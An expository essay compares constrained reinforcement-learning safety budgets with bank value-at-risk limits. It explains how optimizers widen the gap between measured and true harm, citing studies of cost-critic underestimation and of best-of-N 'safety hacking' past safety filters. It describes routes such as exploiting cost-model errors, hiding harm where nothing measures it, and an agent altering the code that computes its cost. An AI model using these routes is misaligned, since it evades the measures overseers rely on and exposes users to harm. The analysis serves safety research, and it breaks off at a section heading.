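# How optimizers game numeric safety budgets, with evidence from bank risk limits

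## Cost budgets for AI agents and risk limits for traders

A safety budget caps an AI agent's measured cost while the agent maximizes its reward. The cost represents a harm the designers want to limit, such as collisions for a self-driving car or harmful answers for a chatbot. As long as the cost stays within the budget, training can favor whatever behavior earns the most reward. Banks have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. Their traders seek profit under risk limits, which cap the risk that a statistical model reports for their positions. Regulators also require each bank to hold capital in proportion to similar figures.

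Cost budgets and risk limits both cap a measured quantity. The true cost of an action is the harm it does or risks, and the measured cost is the figure a cost function or risk model assigns to it. The measurement gap is true cost minus measured cost. If the gap widens, harm can grow while the measured cost stays within the budget. An optimizer that seeks reward under such a budget, whether a training algorithm or a trader with a bonus at stake, therefore has a reason to widen the gap. Banks have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have, so their record is a useful comparison for the newer experiments.

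### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In its standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent finds itself in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The constrained version adds a cost to every step and a ceiling on the total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and write the problem, for a policy π and a single cost, as follows:

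maximize R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, c is the cost, γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps, E denotes the expected value and d is the budget. The meaning of "safety budget" varies a little. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for the part of the budget that a policy has not used, d − C(π). A bank's risk limit corresponds more naturally to d itself.

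The constraint applies to the average cost across runs, so a budget of 1 unit per run allows 99 harmless runs and one that costs 100. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that a budget for expected cost guarantees nothing about any single run. Stricter versions cap the cost at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limits, since exceeding them once can ruin the hardware, but they add that such hard constraints are difficult to learn and often need a separate safety filter.

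Budgets are appealing because people find it easier to specify an acceptable outcome than to set the right penalty for a bad one. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing such methods, came with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, the designers have to guess the right amount, and the car may learn to drive recklessly and pay the fines if trips earn enough. A budget lets them choose the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

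The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the agent trains on the penalized reward r − λc. After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the cost was above d and lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost was below d. Many systems also train a cost critic, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as an estimate of the future cost from a given state. The critic lets the agent respond to harm that is still several steps away, and it also means that part of the measured cost is a prediction.

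Researchers have applied these methods to driving, robots, drones and medical treatment, and since 2023 to language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. From these labels they trained a reward model and a separate cost model, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They then trained the language model to maximize the reward score under a constraint on the cost score. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every answer satisfies the constraint, they constrained the average cost score instead, so in principle several very harmless answers can offset a harmful one. Over three rounds of training, human evaluators found that the model became more helpful and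 less harmful.

Later work extends this design. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) includes language-model agents that make clinical decisions under cost constraints, and *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot models under a budget on costs estimated by a learned world simulator. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and apply the penalized score when it generates answers, for instance by sampling several and keeping the one that scores best. In all the language-model and simulator cases, the budget limits a cost estimated by another model, which can be wrong.

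### Value at risk, risk limits and capital

The usual measure of a trading desk's risk is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a stated probability. Suppose a desk's risk model applies the price movements of each of the past 500 trading days to the current portfolio. The six largest losses are $40 million, $22 million, $15 million, $12 million, $11 million and $10 million. The loss exceeds $10 million on five of the 500 days, or 1%, so the one-day 99% VaR is $10 million. The VaR would be the same if the largest loss were $400 million instead of $40 million.

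This method is called historical simulation. The Basle Committee (now spelled Basel), which brings together bank supervisors from the major economies, described two others in *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995). One works from the volatilities and correlations of market prices, and the other draws random scenarios. All three require the bank to choose a holding period, a confidence level and which stretch of past data to use. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, reports that JP Morgan put its average daily VaR for 1996 at $36 million at a 95% confidence level, so the bank should have expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

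VaR affects traders through risk limits. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, explain that large financial institutions calculate risk figures such as VaR daily or weekly and compare them with the relevant limits. A desk whose VaR reaches its limit has to cut positions or get the limit raised. Below the limit, it may trade as it sees fit and has a strong incentive to earn as much as it can without exceeding the limit.

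A second constraint applies to the bank as a whole. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other creditors. Regulators weight a bank's assets by their measured risk and require capital of at least 8% of the total, known as risk-weighted assets. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) extended this rule to trading. It set the capital charge at the previous day's VaR or three times the average daily VaR of the preceding sixty business days, whichever was higher. Banks had to calculate this VaR at 99% confidence for a ten-day holding period, which they could do by multiplying a one-day figure by the square root of ten.

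If the desk above keeps its one-day VaR at $10 million, its ten-day VaR is about $31.6 million, and its required capital is three times that, or about $95 million. To combine this charge with the requirement for loans, the bank multiplies it by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, which adds about $1.19 billion to its risk-weighted assets. As long as the sixty-day average of ten-day VaR determines the charge, each dollar cut from that average frees three dollars of capital.

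The VaR in this formula came from the bank's own model. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, regulators had never allowed this before. The committee's first proposal, in 1993, had been a standard method for all banks. Banks objected that it gave them no incentive to improve their risk management, rewarded diversification too little, and would make them calculate the same risk twice, once with their own more accurate models and once with a cruder official one. These complaints were reasonable, because a uniform formula ignores much of what a bank knows about its own positions, and the committee did not want its rules to hold back better methods.

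The committee did check how closely the models agreed. In the second half of 1994, fifteen banks ran a test portfolio of about 350 positions through their models, using the same holding period and confidence level. The raw results differed widely, but after the committee allowed for misread inputs and different treatments of options, slightly over half fell within a fairly close range. Much of the remaining spread came from choices such as how many months or years of price history to use. A bank could therefore get noticeably different risk estimates for the same positions by choosing among several defensible models. The committee recognized this danger and wrote that using models to set capital requirements must not create a bias toward less rigorous assumptions.

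### Why a measurement gap pays

A short derivation shows where such a bias comes from, for banks and for AI agents alike. Let C be the true cost of a policy, Ĉ its measured cost and G the measurement gap, so that Ĉ = C − G. The budget applies to Ĉ, since nothing else is available to the optimizer. With a multiplier λ, the optimizer therefore maximizes

R − λ(Ĉ − d)

and, after substituting C − G for Ĉ, this becomes

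R − λ(C − d) + λG.

The first two terms are what the designers wanted, which is reward minus a penalty for true harm above the budget. The last term rewards the policy when measured harm understates true harm. A policy gains λ if it reduces true harm by one unit, and gains the same amount if it leaves true harm unchanged but widens the gap between true and measured harm by one unit.

The size of the bonus depends on how tight the budget is. At the optimum, λ equals the reward that the agent would gain from one more unit of budget, which is why Chittepu and colleagues call it a shadow price for harmfulness. If the budget does not bind, λ is zero and the gap adds no bonus. If it does bind, each unit of gap works like an extra unit of budget that nobody approved, because C − G ≤ d is the same as C ≤ d + G. A stricter budget usually makes that extra unit worth more, so tightening a budget on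 a poor measure cuts harm but also increases the reward for mismeasurement. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images under limits of 20%, 10% and 5% on harmful answers. The multiplier λ ended at 0, 1.42 and 3.78 respectively, and at the 5% limit it was still rising when training stopped.

None of this requires an intent to deceive. The training algorithm calculates r − λĉ from recorded numbers, not from true cost, and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In the method of Chittepu and colleagues, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by exp((r − λĉ)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the original model. If the cost model underestimates the harm of one answer by g, that answer's weight is exp(λg/β) times what it would be with correct measurement, or about 7.4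 times when λg/β is 2. However, an answer that the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero, no matter how badly the cost model misjudges it.

Whether an optimizer reduces harm or widens the gap between measured and actual harm depends on which loses less reward. In the self-driving car example, if λ is 200 units of reward per measured collision, driving more slowly might prevent one collision and lose 150 units from missed trips, for a net gain of 50. Taking a route where light scrapes don't trigger the car's sensor might remove one collision from the record and lose only 20 units, for a net gain of 180. Training would then favor the route over slower driving. In practice, an optimizer will probably do some of both, starting with whatever lowers measured harm with the least loss of reward.

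The argument holds only if the gap varies with the policy. If a cost model understates every policy's harm by the same amount, λG is constant and favors no behavior over any other, though the agent still causes more harm than intended. Han proved a version of this overshoot and tested it. When the multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the true rate of harmful answers equals the budget minus the scorer's average bias, which is d + G in the notation above. Han then cubed the scorer's probabilities, so that 0.5 became 0.125. This lowered the average score without changing the ranking of answers. Under a 10% budget, the multiplier fell to zero in all three training runs, and harm on new prompts averaged 12.2%, compared with 7.5% with the unmodified scores. Because Han imposed this gap, the experiment shows how a gap affects a budget but not whether training will steer a policy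 toward one. With a different scorer, the error in measured refusals stayed about the same during training, but the error in measured harm shifted as the policy changed, which hints that real gaps can move.

A trader at a VaR limit faces a shadow price, the profit from one more dollar of permitted VaR, without anyone having to specify a multiplier. The capital rule adds an explicit price by requiring three dollars of capital for each dollar of average ten-day VaR. If shareholders expect a 10% annual return, each dollar of VaR costs the bank about 30 cents a year, and each dollar by which measured VaR falls short of the true figure saves the same amount. The Basel Committee had several reasons for multiplying VaR by three, one of which was to allow for weaknesses in the models. Tripling VaR is a sensible cushion against a fixed error, but it also triples the capital that a bank saves by making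 the error larger.

### Goodhart's law and the routes to a lower reading

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In Daníelsson's wording, "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." Daníelsson adds a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

His main argument for the corollary differs from the derivation above. He argues that prices depend on what traders do, so when many banks follow similar models and limits, they all sell at once in a crisis, and forecasts based on data from calm periods no longer hold. He thinks this happened after Russia's crisis in 1998. He also makes the narrower point that VaR is easy to manipulate because it depends on a single point of the loss distribution. "Breaks down" is a stronger claim than the algebra supports. The term λG creates pressure toward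 mismeasurement, but how far the measure fails depends on how easily the optimizer can widen the gap.

There are four main ways to do that:

- Selecting underestimated actions. Any imperfect cost model rates some actions as safer than they are. An optimizer that compares many actions by reward and measured cost will pick these more often than chance would, even if the model's errors are random.
- Moving harm into the tail. A desk can accept a small chance of an enormous loss in exchange for fewer moderate ones, and a 99% VaR will not register the enormous loss if its probability is below 1%. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, would register it if the model included it.
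- Placing harm where or when nothing measures it. The Basle Committee conceded in 1996 that banks typically calculated VaR from end-of-day positions, which leaves out risks that traders take on and close within the day. An AI agent's cost function likewise covers only the events that its designers thought to record.
- Changing the measure. A bank that chooses its own model can replace it with one that reports less risk, as JPMorgan did in January 2012 for a portfolio that went on to lose $6.2 billion that year. An AI agent could do the equivalent if its actions can reach the budget or the code that computes the cost.

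## Choosing actions whose cost is underestimated

A cost measure can be right on average and still understate the cost of the actions that an optimizer picks. Suppose the budget is 1.0 and every available action truly costs 1.2, so none should pass. The measured cost is the true cost plus normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. An action passes if the noise lowers its measured cost by at least one standard deviation, so an agent with only one action to consider would exceed the budget unnoticed about 16% of the time.

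An agent that can choose among 20 such actions, with independent errors, has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that passes, since all 20 fail with probability 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. The lowest of the 20 measured costs averages about 0.83, well within budget. The errors still average zero across all actions, but selecting only those that pass favors underestimates. The selected actions have an average measured cost of about 0.9 and a true cost of 1.2, a gap of about 0.3.

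The effect is stronger if harmful actions also earn more. Suppose ten of the 20 actions have a true cost of 0.8, while the other ten have a true cost of 1.2 and bring a higher reward. About 84% of the safe actions and 16% of the harmful ones pass the check, so it works fairly well. An agent that chose at random among the actions that passed would pick a harmful one about 16% of the time. But an agent that takes the highest reward picks a harmful action whenever at least one has passed, which happens 82% of the time. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win it and overpay.

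A stricter threshold reduces this risk but rejects more acceptable actions. With 20 actions that each truly cost 1.2, the designers would have to reject everything with a measured cost above about 0.72 to return the chance of any passing to 16%. An action that truly costs 0.8 would then pass only 35% of the time, instead of 84%. Measuring the chosen action a second time rejects fewer acceptable actions, and an action that passed by luck has only a 16% chance of passing again. This works only if the second measurement's error is independent of the first. A learned cost model usually gives the same output for the same input, so its errors repeat even though the designers can't predict them, and an optimizer that finds one can keep exploiting it.

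### Traders and the errors in a covariance matrix

Traders often know where their bank's risk model is wrong, so they can do better than chance at finding positions whose risk it underestimates. Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, described this as a previously unrecognized source of bias. They studied VaR estimates based on a covariance matrix, a table of how much each asset's price varies and how closely each pair of prices moves together. A bank estimates the matrix from past data, and a trader who follows the same markets every day will often know which estimates are out of date. The trader can then choose positions whose reported VaR is lower than their true VaR, and so take more risk than the limit is supposed to allow.

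A small error in an estimated correlation can hide a large amount of risk. Suppose a trader buys $10 million of one stock and sells short $10 million of another, each with a daily volatility of 2%. If the correlation between them is 0.9, gains on one position offset most of the losses on the other, and the one-day 99% VaR is about $208,000. Now suppose the 0.9 was estimated from the past two years, and the trader knows that the companies' businesses have since diverged and that the correlation is really 0.8. The true VaR is then about $294,000, which is 41% higher than the model's estimate. Hedged positions like this one are especially sensitive to correlation errors because their measured risk is a small difference between two large exposures.

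Ju and Pearson also argue that the bias can arise without any such knowledge. A trader only has to use the estimated matrix for some aim, such as finding the combination of positions with the lowest reported risk. That search favors assets whose volatility the matrix understates and hedges that look more reliable in the matrix than they are. Ju and Pearson calculated the bias under three assumptions about traders' motives and behavior. VaR estimates were too low under all three, and in some circumstances the bias was very large.

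The size of the underestimate depends on how many assets the trader can combine and how much data the bank has. A covariance matrix for 50 assets contains 1,275 separate estimates, and one for 100 assets 5,050, so the number of estimates grows much faster than the data available to make them. In portfolio management, Basak, Jagannathan and Ma (2004) showed that the estimated variance of a portfolio built to minimize risk significantly understates its true variance, and that the bias grows with the number of assets.

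A standard calculation, separate from the estimates in either paper, gives a sense of the sizes. Assume that daily returns are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, that the true covariances never change, and that the trader can buy or short any of n assets. The bank estimates the covariance matrix from T days of data. A trader who minimizes reported variance is in effect fitting n − 1 hedge ratios to those T days, and some of the fit is to accidents in the data. This has two consequences:

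- The reported variance falls below the lowest variance that is truly achievable, by a factor of roughly 1 − n/T.
- The portfolio's true variance is higher than that minimum, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − n/T), because hedges fitted to accidents don't work as well on later days.

VaR is proportional to the square root of variance, so reported VaR is about (1 − n/T) times true VaR. A trader who knew the true covariances could hide far more risk. For large n and T, the portfolio with the most hidden risk has a reported VaR of about (1 − √(n/T)) times its true VaR.

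| Assets | Days of data | Reported VaR as a share of true VaR, trader minimizes reported risk | Reported VaR as a share of true VaR, trader knows and fully exploits the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 96% | 80% |
| 50 | 250 | 80% | 55% |
| 100 | 250 | 60% | 37% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 95% | 78% |

If the trader had fixed the portfolio before the data came in, the share would be close to 100% in every row, so the whole bias comes from choosing the portfolio after seeing the estimates. With 50 assets and a year of data, even a trader who isn't trying to hide anything will have losses that exceed the 99% VaR on about 3% of days, or roughly eight days a year instead of two or three. That many exceptions might show up in backtesting.

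Using more data, as in the last row, would remove most of the problem in this idealized market, but it may not in a real one. A four-year window includes prices from conditions that no longer hold, and these cause errors in the risk estimate that an experienced trader can recognize. A longer history therefore reduces the errors that traders exploit by accident but may increase the ones they can exploit on purpose.

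Ju and Pearson suggested that their results could also be used to correct VaR estimates, and Basak, Jagannathan and Ma developed an estimator for minimum-risk portfolios that avoids the bias. These corrections are useful, but the right size depends on what the trader is trying to do. In the table, with the same 50 assets and 250 days, reported VaR has to be multiplied by about 1.25 in one case and 1.8 in the other. A bank would have to guess its traders' motives, or apply the larger correction to everyone and restrict honest traders too much.

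These calculations show what traders could do, but they don't record actual trading. They are consistent with later work. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) found that risk forecasts from small samples are extremely uncertain, and that a bank can easily underreport VaR on purpose without breaking any rules. This is possible because a figure at the low end of a wide range of reasonable estimates is hard to call wrong.

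### Learned cost critics

An AI agent that relies on a cost critic, usually a neural network, can develop a similar bias even if it has no information about where the critic's estimates are wrong. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that cost critics systematically underestimate costs, and that this is a major reason agents exceed their budgets during training.

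The problem starts with how a critic learns. It cannot wait for the whole future to unfold after every action, so it learns one prediction from another. In the simplest methods, the Bellman update moves the predicted cost Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s toward the target

c + γ min Q(s′, a′),

where c is the cost just incurred, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The minimum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. It appears because an agent that is over its budget is trying to reduce cost, so the update assumes that it will next take the action with the lowest predicted cost.

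The minimum of several noisy predictions is too low on average. Suppose two actions are available in the next state, each with a true future cost of 1.0, and each prediction is independently off by 0.2, upward or downward with equal probability. The lower prediction is 0.8 in three cases out of four and 1.2 only when both errors are upward. It averages 0.9, even though each prediction is correct on average. With ten actions, the lowest prediction would average almost exactly 0.8.

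The Bellman update then carries the error backward and accumulates it, because each state's prediction includes the low prediction for the next state. If taking the minimum lowers the estimate by 0.1 at every step, the total bias B satisfies B = γ(B − 0.1), which gives B = −0.1γ/(1 − γ). That is −0.9 for γ = 0.9 and −9.9 for γ = 0.99. A small error can therefore matter over a long horizon, although these figures are close to a worst case because they assume new errors of the same size at every step and no correction from experience.

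Many modern algorithms choose actions with a separate network, the actor, instead of taking an explicit minimum. They adjust the actor gradually in the direction that the critic predicts will help. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to this case by adapting an earlier analysis of reward critics. When the agent is over budget, training moves the actor toward actions with low predicted cost. Some of those actions do have a lower true cost, but for others the prediction is too low, so the average predicted cost of the new behavior falls further than its true cost. The same should happen within the budget whenever the Lagrange multiplier is positive, because the actor is then still rewarded for low predicted cost.

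Reward critics have the opposite bias: they overestimate, because agents choose actions with high estimated rewards. Researchers have worked on this problem for many years, and a standard remedy, used in the TD3 algorithm, is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Underestimated cost has had less attention, though it does more direct damage. Agents learn from both errors, but overestimating a reward wastes some effort, while underestimating a cost leads to the collision or fall that the budget was meant to limit.

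Gao and colleagues tested whether the bias occurs in practice in two quite different, established algorithms. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) keeps each new policy close to the previous one and requires its predicted cost to stay within the budget. The PID Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty for each unit of cost with the kind of controller that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. At various points in training, the researchers compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms' critics consistently and significantly underestimated cost in several simulated environments.

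Neither algorithm relies on the critic alone. CPO, for instance, starts from the recorded cost of the current policy and uses the critic only to predict how the next update will change it. If the prediction is too low, the new policy's recorded cost will show the overrun. The trained policy can therefore end up within budget despite a poor critic. This check helps less during training, because each error is discovered only after the agent has exceeded the budget. Those overruns could matter when training a real robot, though they hardly matter in simulation.

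### Remembering where harm occurred

Gao and colleagues' correction, called MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), raises the critic's predictions near states where the agent has already caused harm. The agent stores these unsafe states in a memory, in compressed form. In each new state it looks up the ten most similar states in the memory and gives each one a similarity score of ξ/(l² + ξ), where l is the distance between the two states and ξ is 0.001. An exact match scores 1, and a state at distance 0.1 scores about 0.09. The square root of the total, after normalization, is an "intrinsic cost" that the algorithm adds to the real one. The critic's target becomes

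c + βk + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where k is the intrinsic cost and β determines how much it counts. The critic thus predicts a higher cost as the agent approaches a known danger, even before anything has gone wrong.

Too large an addition would make the agent overcautious, so MICE adjusts β as it learns. It compares the critic's predictions with the costs the agent actually incurs, raising β if the predictions are too low and lowering it if they are too high. A discount also shrinks β over time, so the added cost eventually fades out. MICE also keeps each new policy close to the one that produced the memories, since a very different policy might encounter dangers that the memory doesn't contain.

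The researchers tested MICE on four navigation tasks, where simulated vehicles had to avoid hazards or boundaries, and four running tasks, where simulated bodies had to stay under a speed limit. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with a cost budget of 25, and each experiment used six random seeds. MICE exceeded the budget much less than the comparison methods on the navigation tasks and stayed within it throughout training on the running tasks. Its rewards were generally similar to the other methods' or better. The PID Lagrangian method earned more on one running task, but only by breaking the limit. Under MICE, the critic's average error moved close to zero, which supports the claim that underestimation had contributed to the violations. A version that adapted TD3's two-critic remedy to costs was less accurate and did worse on both cost and reward.

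In another comparison, the researchers replaced the intrinsic cost with a fixed amount of 3, 5 or 15 in every state. Rewards fell, and agents broke the budget more often with an addition of 5 than with 3. A uniform addition raises the estimated cost of every action by about the same amount, so it doesn't stop the agent from preferring the actions whose cost the critic most underestimates. A correction has to be larger where the underestimation is larger, and MICE uses its memory of past harm to estimate where that is.

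The theoretical guarantees are weaker than the experimental results. Gao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far one MICE update can exceed the budget, and it is lower than CPO's by the amount of intrinsic cost that the new policy accumulates. But the limit contains a term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so it may permit very large violations. Their proof that the critic eventually becomes accurate assumes a finite number of states, a table instead of a neural network, and infinitely many visits to every state and action, including the dangerous ones.

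MICE also depends on a reliable record of harm. In the experiments, the simulator reported every cost without error, and the memory stored each state where that cost was above zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real cost signals may be noisy, and suggest storing states whose expected total cost exceeds a threshold instead. They also suggest filling the memory from existing datasets for uses such as driving, where letting an agent discover dangers itself would be too expensive. Neither change would help with a harm that the cost function doesn't record.

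### Learned cost models in language-model training

Training a language model usually doesn't even produce a reliable record of past harm. A simulator can record that a car has hit a wall, but nothing in the training process records that an answer was dangerous. Instead, as in Safe RLHF, a separate model trained on human labels estimates the cost of each answer. If that model underestimates the harm of an answer, the recorded cost contains the same error as the prediction, and the Lagrange multiplier responds to the recorded cost. More training then gives the language model more chances to exploit the error, and nothing in the training process discourages it from doing so.

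The weighting factor from the method of Chittepu and colleagues, exp(λg/β), gives the size of the effect. (Here g is the amount by which the cost model underestimates an answer's harm, and β is again the strength of the pull toward the original model, not the weight in MICE.) Suppose the cost model's errors average zero over the original model's answers, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and have nothing to do with either reward or true cost. Weighting answers by this factor shifts the average error from zero to

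λs²/β.

If λ/β is 2 and s is 0.5, the trained model's answers are on average 0.5 units more harmful than measured. If the budget is binding, their average true cost therefore exceeds the budget by 0.5 units. The gap is proportional to λ, so a stricter budget widens it, other things equal. It is also proportional to the square of s, so halving the cost model's typical error would cut the gap to a quarter.

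This gives developers a reason to invest in accurate cost models and to keep the trained model fairly close to the original. They could also collect new human labels on the trained model's answers, since the cost model's errors on the original model's answers no longer represent the errors that matter. But the formula assumes that errors are equally common in all answers, whether they are harmful or harmless and whether their reward is high or low. Errors mainly in high-reward answers would be worse, and learned safety filters provide evidence about that case.

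### Safety hacking in best-of-N sampling

A developer can use a cost model without any further training. In constrained best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same request, a safety filter discards the ones it scores as unsafe, and the system returns whichever remaining answer a reward model scores highest. If no answer passes, the system returns none. Developers like best-of-N methods because raising N often improves the answers. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied how raising N affects safety. They define safety hacking as selecting an unsafe answer that passes the filter.

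They divide the problem into contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, and it depends on the filter. Amplification is how much choosing the highest-reward answer then favors the unsafe ones. In the earlier example with ten safe and ten harmful actions, contamination was about 16%, and the preference for reward raised the chance of a harmful choice to 82%.

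To calculate the combined effect, choose any reward score t. Let a be the probability that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe answer. If none of the N answers is of the first kind and at least one is of the second, the system is certain to return an unsafe answer. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

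(1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer can. Then a is 0, b is 0.01, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.99ᴺ. The system returns an unsafe answer with probability at least 0.63 for N = 100 and 0.99 for N = 500. If another 0.1% of answers were safe and also scored above t, the lower bound for N = 500 would drop from 0.99 to 0.60.

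At large N, the outcome thus depends on the most extreme reward scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if, as N grows, unsafe answers keep reaching scores that safe answers almost never reach. A very accurate filter doesn't prevent this. They construct a case in which a model has only two answers and gives the unsafe one once in 1,000 attempts. The filter barely passes the unsafe answer, and the reward model scores it slightly above the safe one. The filter's root-mean-square error is at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would look excellent on a test set, yet about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of returning the unsafe answer.

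In a simulation of the transition from mostly safe to almost entirely unsafe choices, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones that pass have a true reward of 0.2, so a good reward model would usually choose a safe one. But the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones that pass. With one sample, 2.3% of returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20.

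The reversal comes from the spread in reward scores. Among 8,192 samples, about 3,200 safe answers pass the filter, and the highest reward score among them is around 1.5. Only about 80 unsafe answers pass, but their scores vary so much that the highest is around 2.6. Choosing at random among the answers that passed kept the unsafe share near its original level at every N, so the filter's errors alone could not have caused the increase. Wachi and colleagues chose the error sizes to produce this result, so whether real reward models make such errors has to be tested separately.

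### The same filter with two reward models

They tested it on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight language model, wrote 256 answers. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and the reward model came from Dai and colleagues' work on Safe RLHF. Since nobody can observe true harm directly, they used a third model, the HarmBench classifier, to judge which answers were actually unsafe.

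By this standard, 9.1% of the answers the system returned were unsafe with one sample per prompt, and 13.4% were unsafe with 256. Wachi and colleagues split this rate into two parts. The first covers cases where every answer that passed the filter was unsafe, so the reward model could not have chosen a safe one. These cases account for all of the harm with one sample, but only 1.6 percentage points with 256. In the remaining cases, which made up 11.7 points, at least one safe answer had passed the filter but an unsafe one had a higher reward score. More sampling gave the system more safe answers to choose from, but it more often returned an unsafe answer when a safe one was available. A different filter, ShieldGemma, produced the same pattern with a smaller overall increase.

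The researchers then replaced the reward model with a newer one from Skywork and kept everything else the same, including the answers, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels. The unsafe share now fell as N grew, from 9.1% to 6.8%. The part that the reward model could not affect stayed at 1.6 points, while the part due to unsafe answers outscoring safe ones dropped from 11.7 points to 5.3. The entire difference therefore came from how the two models ranked the answers.

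Testing a safety filter by itself is not enough to show that the system using it is safe. The filter's error rate was identical in both experiments, but selecting from 256 answers increased harm in one and reduced it in the other. A developer could approve a filter with one reward model, later switch to a reward model that looks better on ordinary requests, and make the system less safe without changing the filter. Developers therefore need to test the filter and reward model together, at the value of N they intend to use.

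Dai and colleagues trained the first reward model only on judgments of helpfulness, which may explain part of the difference. On a harmful request, such a model may well score a compliant answer above a refusal. Training it this way was sensible in Safe RLHF, where a separate cost model penalized harm, but it means that any harmful answer the safety model misses is likely to get a high reward. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, keeping reward and safety entirely separate makes a budget easier to set but also makes errors in the safety measure more harmful.

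The prompts were all adversarial, so the 9.1% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Some of the apparent safety hacking may also be HarmBench mislabeling borderline answers that Llama Guard judged correctly. Such errors could affect the size of the difference between the two reward models, but they can't easily explain why the models moved in opposite directions on the same labels. The favorable result with Skywork holds only up to 256 samples, and unsafe answers could still have the more extreme scores in a larger sample.

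### Limiting how far selection can go

One response is to stop the system from concentrating so heavily on the highest score. Wachi and colleagues measure concentration by comparing the system's final choices with a random choice among all answers that pass the filter. Their coefficient C is 1 if the two are the same. It is 100 if the system always returns one particular answer that makes up 1% of the passing answers. If κ is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, the probability of returning an unsafe one is at most

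κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)).

With κ at 2.5%, as in the simulation, a system that keeps C at 2 will return an unsafe answer at most 18% of the time. With C at 1.1, the limit is about 7%. The limit does not depend on N, so taking more samples cannot push the probability of an unsafe answer toward 1.

Their method for keeping C low, constrained pessimistic sampling, draws the final answer at random from those that pass, favoring those with higher reward scores. It first caps the scores so that an extremely high one cannot dominate the draw, and a setting determines how strongly the remaining differences count. In the simulation, this prevented most of the shift toward unsafe answers. In the language-model test with the first reward model, it kept the unsafe share closer to the level of random choice. By design, it also achieved less measured reward than ordinary best-of-N sampling.

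Such a limit does not remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter. Even at C = 1, the system returns them at the rate κ, and only a better filter can lower that rate. A small average filter error guarantees a small κ, provided that enough answers pass, but it doesn't guarantee that a system searching for the highest reward will return unsafe answers equally rarely.

Limiting concentration also limits useful selection. With the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, versus 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N sampling. This reward model tended to rank safe answers higher, so following it less closely made the system less safe. The limit protects against a reward model that favors the filter's mistakes, but it has a downside when the reward model doesn't favor them. A developer who doesn't know which kind of reward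 model they have, or who expects to raise N far beyond what they have tested, has good reason to use the limit anyway.

The proofs and experiments concern a system that samples its answers independently and filters them once. Increasingly, agents instead try something, check the score and revise. An agent that can repeatedly check its attempts against a safety filter could learn which kinds of unsafe answer get through, much as a trader learns where a covariance matrix is out of date. Wachi and colleagues think such search may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but they have not measured this.

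## Moving harm into rare, extreme outcomes

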